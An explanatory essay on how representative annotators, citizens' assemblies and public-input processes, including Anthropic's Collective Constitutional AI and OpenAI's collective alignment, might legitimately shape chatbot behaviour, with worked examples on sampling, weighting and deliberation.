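Whether a joke offends a group is a fact about people's opinions, and the usual way to learn it is to ask a representative sample of the right people. Suppose a joke about a religious minority offends 70% of its members, who make up 2% of adults, and 10% of everyone else. In a perfect national sample, the share who find it offensive is

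0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.10 ≈ 0.11

A sample of the minority would show a developer that the joke was more harmful than the 11% alone might suggest. Coyne adds that someone who knows a community well may be able to report its views without being a typical member.

Experts can check some facts about abortion, such as what the law allows and how risky a procedure is. But reasonable people persistently disagree about whether abortion is wrong, and no independent standard settles whether a chatbot should take a side. Coyne argues that designers can either decide such questions themselves or give annotators the authority to decide, and prefers to give annotators that authority on political controversies because the decision affects the whole community. Representativeness matters most here because nobody elected the annotators and they have no special knowledge, so the main reason to let them decide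 is that they resemble the public.

The role also affects how a developer should word the task and what disagreement means:

| Role | A suitable question | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Which answer best fits company policy? | Some annotators misjudged what the designers want |
| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, is this dose correct? | Somebody is wrong |
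| Evidence about opinions | Would most people in this group find the joke offensive? | Opinions in the group may really vary |
| Authority | Should the chatbot be allowed to give this answer? | People need a fair way to settle the matter |

Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of a project. If a developer recruits a representative sample to speak for the public and then removes everyone who disagrees with the researchers' labels, the remaining annotators think like the researchers. If the developer then claims that the public chose the model's behaviour, it shifts responsibility to people who never had control. Coyne recommends collecting separate data for each quality a developer cares about. For example, social workers could check whether an answer about care homes describes the available care accurately, while members of the public judge how it balances duty against the user's needs.

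### From resemblance to authority

The case for letting representative annotators settle contested questions has five premises.

1. Some questions about a chatbot's behaviour have no correct answer that experts could find.
2. When the answer affects a whole public, that public has a better claim to decide than the company has.
3. Millions of people can't judge every prompt, so a smaller group has to decide for them.
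4. A group may decide for a public if it resembles that public.
5. The annotators resemble the public.

If all five premises are true, the company should train the model to do what the annotators choose. Premise 1 holds for the moral part of the abortion question but not for the drug dose. Premise 2 is plausible for political controversies but much less plausible for tone. Premise 3 is hard to deny. Premise 5 is false for most existing preference data. Better recruitment could bring it closer to the truth, but no improvement in sampling can fix premise 4.

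In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin gave the classic reason to doubt premise 4. As Chasalow and Levy explain, she treated resemblance as only one way of standing for other people. Politicians and lawyers can represent people quite unlike themselves, because those people authorised them and can dismiss them. An annotator in Lyon might share the age, religion and opinions of thousands of other French women, but those women did not appoint her and cannot ask for her reasons or replace her. She may not even know that anyone treats her answers as decisions on their behalf. Her answers can still help a developer estimate what those women would choose, but premise 4 requires more than evidence of their opinions.

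### Selection by lot

Defenders of selection by lot reply that elections are not the only source of authority, since people accept verdicts from juries that nobody elected. Coyne cites the philosophers Alexander Guerrero and Eric Shoemaker, who argue for choosing legislators at random. A lottery also treats people equally, because each adult's average share of the decision is the same as in a vote of the whole country. In a country of 50 million adults, each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of joining an assembly of 1,000 and holding a thousandth of the decision, which is an average share of 1 in 50 million.

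Coyne suggests that annotators could gain authority in this way if they were a random or representative sample of the population and the company agreed to be bound by their decisions, much as a government can set up an independent agency and then leave it alone.

Comparing a panel to a jury is helpful but incomplete. Elected parliaments pass the laws that create juries, and higher courts can overturn some jury verdicts, so the public has authorised the procedure even though it didn't choose the jurors. When a company agrees to be bound by a panel, only the company has consented. Refusals are also a problem, because if only two or three of every hundred people invited agree to serve, the panel is largely self-selected.

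People may also disagree with organisers about who represents them. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the United Kingdom. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually selected by lottery within quotas, who discuss an issue and advise on it. In the first of two surveys, 1,151 people repeatedly chose which of two imaginary members would represent them better. Each profile listed seven characteristics, such as age, gender and region. It also gave the member's party if the assembly was general, or their concern about climate change if the assembly was on that subject. In the second survey, of 576 people, the profiles included both party and climate concern.

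Shared politics mattered most for the general assembly. For the climate assembly, shared climate concern mattered most when the profile didn't show a party, but shared party mattered most when the profile showed both party and climate concern. Demographic resemblance mattered less overall, though it mattered a good deal to some groups. In the general task, people aged 16 to 29 were about 21 percentage points less likely to choose a member from another age group.

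Kalayci and colleagues then simulated 40-person panels drawn from the first survey's respondents and compared the members' climate concern with that of the whole pool. The table shows the panels' average errors as the number of members who would have to be replaced for a perfect match.

| How the simulation selected members | Seats that would have to change |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.8 |
| With quotas for seven demographic characteristics | 3.8 |
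| With quotas for demographics and party | 3.6 |
| With quotas for demographics, party and climate concern | 1.4 |

Party quotas barely helped, even though party and climate concern were moderately related, much as age and sex quotas failed the care-home panel. A developer who wants people to accept a panel's decision on abortion should probably set quotas for views on abortion, with proportions taken from a good survey. The evidence is indirect, because respondents judged imaginary individuals instead of whole panels, and because feeling represented by someone doesn't establish that the person has a right to decide.

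### Whose views count

Premise 2 refers to "a public" without saying which one. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that calling a system aligned requires saying for whom. He distinguishes the people on whose behalf a system acts, such as its users and the company, from the people it affects. For instance, the communities that police watch most closely have the least opportunity to correct software that predicts crime.

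In the care-home case, the users are mostly adult children, and the people affected include their parents. A country's citizens include both, along with many people who will never face the question but may pay for care through their taxes. Suppose 70% of the children and 40% of the parents prefer the needs-first answer. That answer then gets a large majority in a sample of users, 55% in a sample with equal numbers of children and parents, and 40% in a sample of parents. The developer therefore largely decides the outcome by choosing whom to sample. Chasalow and Levy note that projects to involve the public in machine learning usually try to represent the people affected by a system, not a whole nation. They add that when rights such as due process are at stake, an expert advocate from outside the group may protect its members better than a person who resembles them.

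A developer with users in several countries makes a similar choice when it sets weights. Zhang and colleagues collected the Community Alignment data in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. India has about 1.45 billion people, and the other four countries together have about 680 million.

| Country | Equal weight for each country | Equal weight for each person |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20% | 16% |
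| France | 20% | 3% |
| Italy | 20% | 3% |
| Brazil | 20% | 10% |
| India | 20% | 68% |

Suppose 40% of Indians and 70% of people in each of the other countries prefer the needs-first answer. With equal country weights, the combined share is

0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.64

and with population weights it is

0.68 × 0.40 + 0.32 × 0.70 ≈ 0.50

The second figure is slightly below half, so the majority view changes even though the responses are the same. Equal country weights treat each country as one member of the public, just as the United Nations General Assembly gives each country one vote, so one Italian counts as much as about 25 Indians. Population weights treat each person as one member, which lets one country settle most disputes. A developer could also weight countries by their number of users, but this would leave out people who can't afford the service or don't have internet access.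 Statistical methods can't determine which weighting is correct, but they can measure how much precision each one loses. With 3,000 respondents from each country, population weights reduce the effective sample size from 15,000 to about 6,000.

### First reactions and considered opinions

Preference data mostly record first reactions to a pair of answers, whereas members of a citizens' assembly hear evidence and talk to one another before they decide. For example, support for the needs-first answer might fall from 60% of members when they arrive to 45% after they hear from carers, social workers and people who live in care homes.

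A developer who wants to reproduce the public's opinions should use the 60% figure, because the public didn't attend the assembly and the members' views no longer represent theirs. A developer who wants the public to settle a contested question has a reason to use the 45% figure, since the members now know more about what they are deciding. But the organisers chose the speakers, and a different list might have moved opinion the other way. Running several assemblies with different speakers would show how much of the change depends on who speaks.

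Some people seem to value the ability to deliberate in its own right. When Kalayci and colleagues asked respondents what else would help measure how well someone represents them, the most frequent suggestions were qualities such as listening and openness. Only 27 of the 576 respondents made these suggestions, and the question was optional, so the responses don't show how common the view is.

Opinions also change after a developer has collected them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled personal assistants that learn their users' values and also influence them. At each step, an assistant closes a fixed fraction λ of the gap between its estimate and the user's current values. If those values move steadily by v per step, the estimate ends up v / λ behind. The same arithmetic applies to a developer who updates a chatbot from annual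 surveys. If support for an answer rises by 1 point a year and each update closes a tenth of the gap, the chatbot ends up 10 points behind. Tomašev and colleagues warn that assistants could also pull users back towards their older values, so even a faithful match could slow changes in a society's views. This warning rests on a simplified model, not on observations of real users.

### Anthropic's public constitution

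In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the two organisations aimed for a sample roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography. The participants used Polis, an open-source platform for large online discussions, to vote on proposed rules or add their own.

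Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, then trained a model on the resulting principles. The model was less biased on nine social dimensions and did equally well on general tasks. Less bias is a good result, but it doesn't show that the model behaves as the participants wanted.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* emphasises an advantage of written principles over preference data. People can read and debate a list of rules, but they can't read a reward model trained on preferences. But a rule such as "be fair" leaves much to interpretation. The participants decided the wording, but an AI model interpreted it during training, and they had no say in how the model applied it to each answer.

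The 2023 exercise showed that a company can train a working model on principles from a public sample. But it didn't give such a sample continuing control over Claude, which Anthropic trains in 2026 using *Claude's Constitution*.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries for their views on its Model Spec, the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Around a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four candidate answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI had generated three of the four answers to reflect different opinions, which makes it less likely that all the candidates express the same values.

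GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Participants judged the answers and didn't review the Model Spec, so the 80% doesn't show that they approved of the document. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, which may partly explain the agreement.

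Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. After an internal review, it adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. The reviewers considered risks that a person looking at one prompt might overlook, such as whether a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. OpenAI concluded that more consequential changes would need further deliberation and expert advice.

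*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) contains about 15,000 criteria that the study's participants wrote or rated for 986 prompts. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues say that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion in favour of explaining the Islamic context and another against religious commentary unless the user asks for it, while the shorter version doesn't mention Islam.

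Another prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the short list for this prompt, the chatbot should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. It should also keep a neutral tone without personal opinions, which is hard to combine with the first instruction. A sample from more religious communities might well have rejected the first instruction, so the list depends heavily on who took part.

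OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists collective alignment as one way the company is investing in public feedback. Staff from several departments still approve the final changes. In Coyne's terms, participants supply evidence about opinion, which OpenAI weighs against other considerations, but they have no authority over the result.

### Hostile majorities and misleading averages

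Letting a population's views decide a model's behaviour would still leave moral problems, because a majority can be wrong or cruel. Suppose 55% of a country's adults enjoy demeaning jokes about a religious minority that makes up 2% of the population. A perfectly representative sample would approve the jokes, and better sampling would make that result more certain. Coyne notes in discussing majority rule that people can more easily accept losing a vote if they expect to win on other issues, but a small minority might lose on every prompt that concerns it.

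Even accurate data may be the wrong basis for a decision. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the same rates as white customers but paid them only two-thirds of the benefit, and justified this with mortality figures from the census. Chasalow and Levy describe how campaigners won laws against the practice in several northern states. The campaigners argued that mortality could change now that slavery had ended, and that equal treatment was a right regardless of the figures. A developer can similarly protect minorities by setting some limits that no sample of annotators may overrule, although somebody other than the majority then has to choose those limits.

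A chatbot that follows national opinion can judge individuals by their group's average, as the insurers did. If 60% of Indians prefer the duty-first answer and the chatbot gives it to every user in India, it treats the other 40% as if they shared that preference. One respondent to the survey by Kalayci and colleagues objected to matching representatives by background for a similar reason: "You end up stereotyping to try and get that result, which is grim." A national figure can help a developer choose a default, but it is little guide to what a particular user thinks. The chatbot can learn more by asking users what matters to them.

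### Whether developers would decide better

Leaving these decisions to developers doesn't make them neutral. A company that ignores public opinion on abortion still has to choose how its chatbot handles the subject, and refusing to take a side is a choice that some people oppose. Coyne warns that relying on designers' preferences risks elitism and paternalism, because it gives an arbitrary few the power to decide. Huang and colleagues describe a growing consensus that developers shouldn't decide alone how language models behave.

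This reply weakens the case for letting developers decide, but it doesn't show that a sample of the population should decide instead. One advantage of leaving the decision to developers is that people know whom to blame. If a panel has binding authority and its decision harms someone, the company can say it had no right to interfere, and the panel's members may be anonymous. OpenAI consults the public but keeps the final decision, so the company remains responsible. That seems defensible as long as the company publishes what people asked for, explains what it rejected, and doesn't describe the result as the public's decision.

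A population's views should count most when a rule has to be the same for everyone, such as whether a chatbot volunteers an opinion on abortion. They should count less when users can choose for themselves. On the care-home question, a chatbot can set out both starting points and then follow the user's own values. A 60% majority's preference for the needs-first answer is a poor reason to push this user towards it. But the father isn't part of the conversation, so the developer still has to decide how far the chatbot should raise his interests with a user who hasn't mentioned them.
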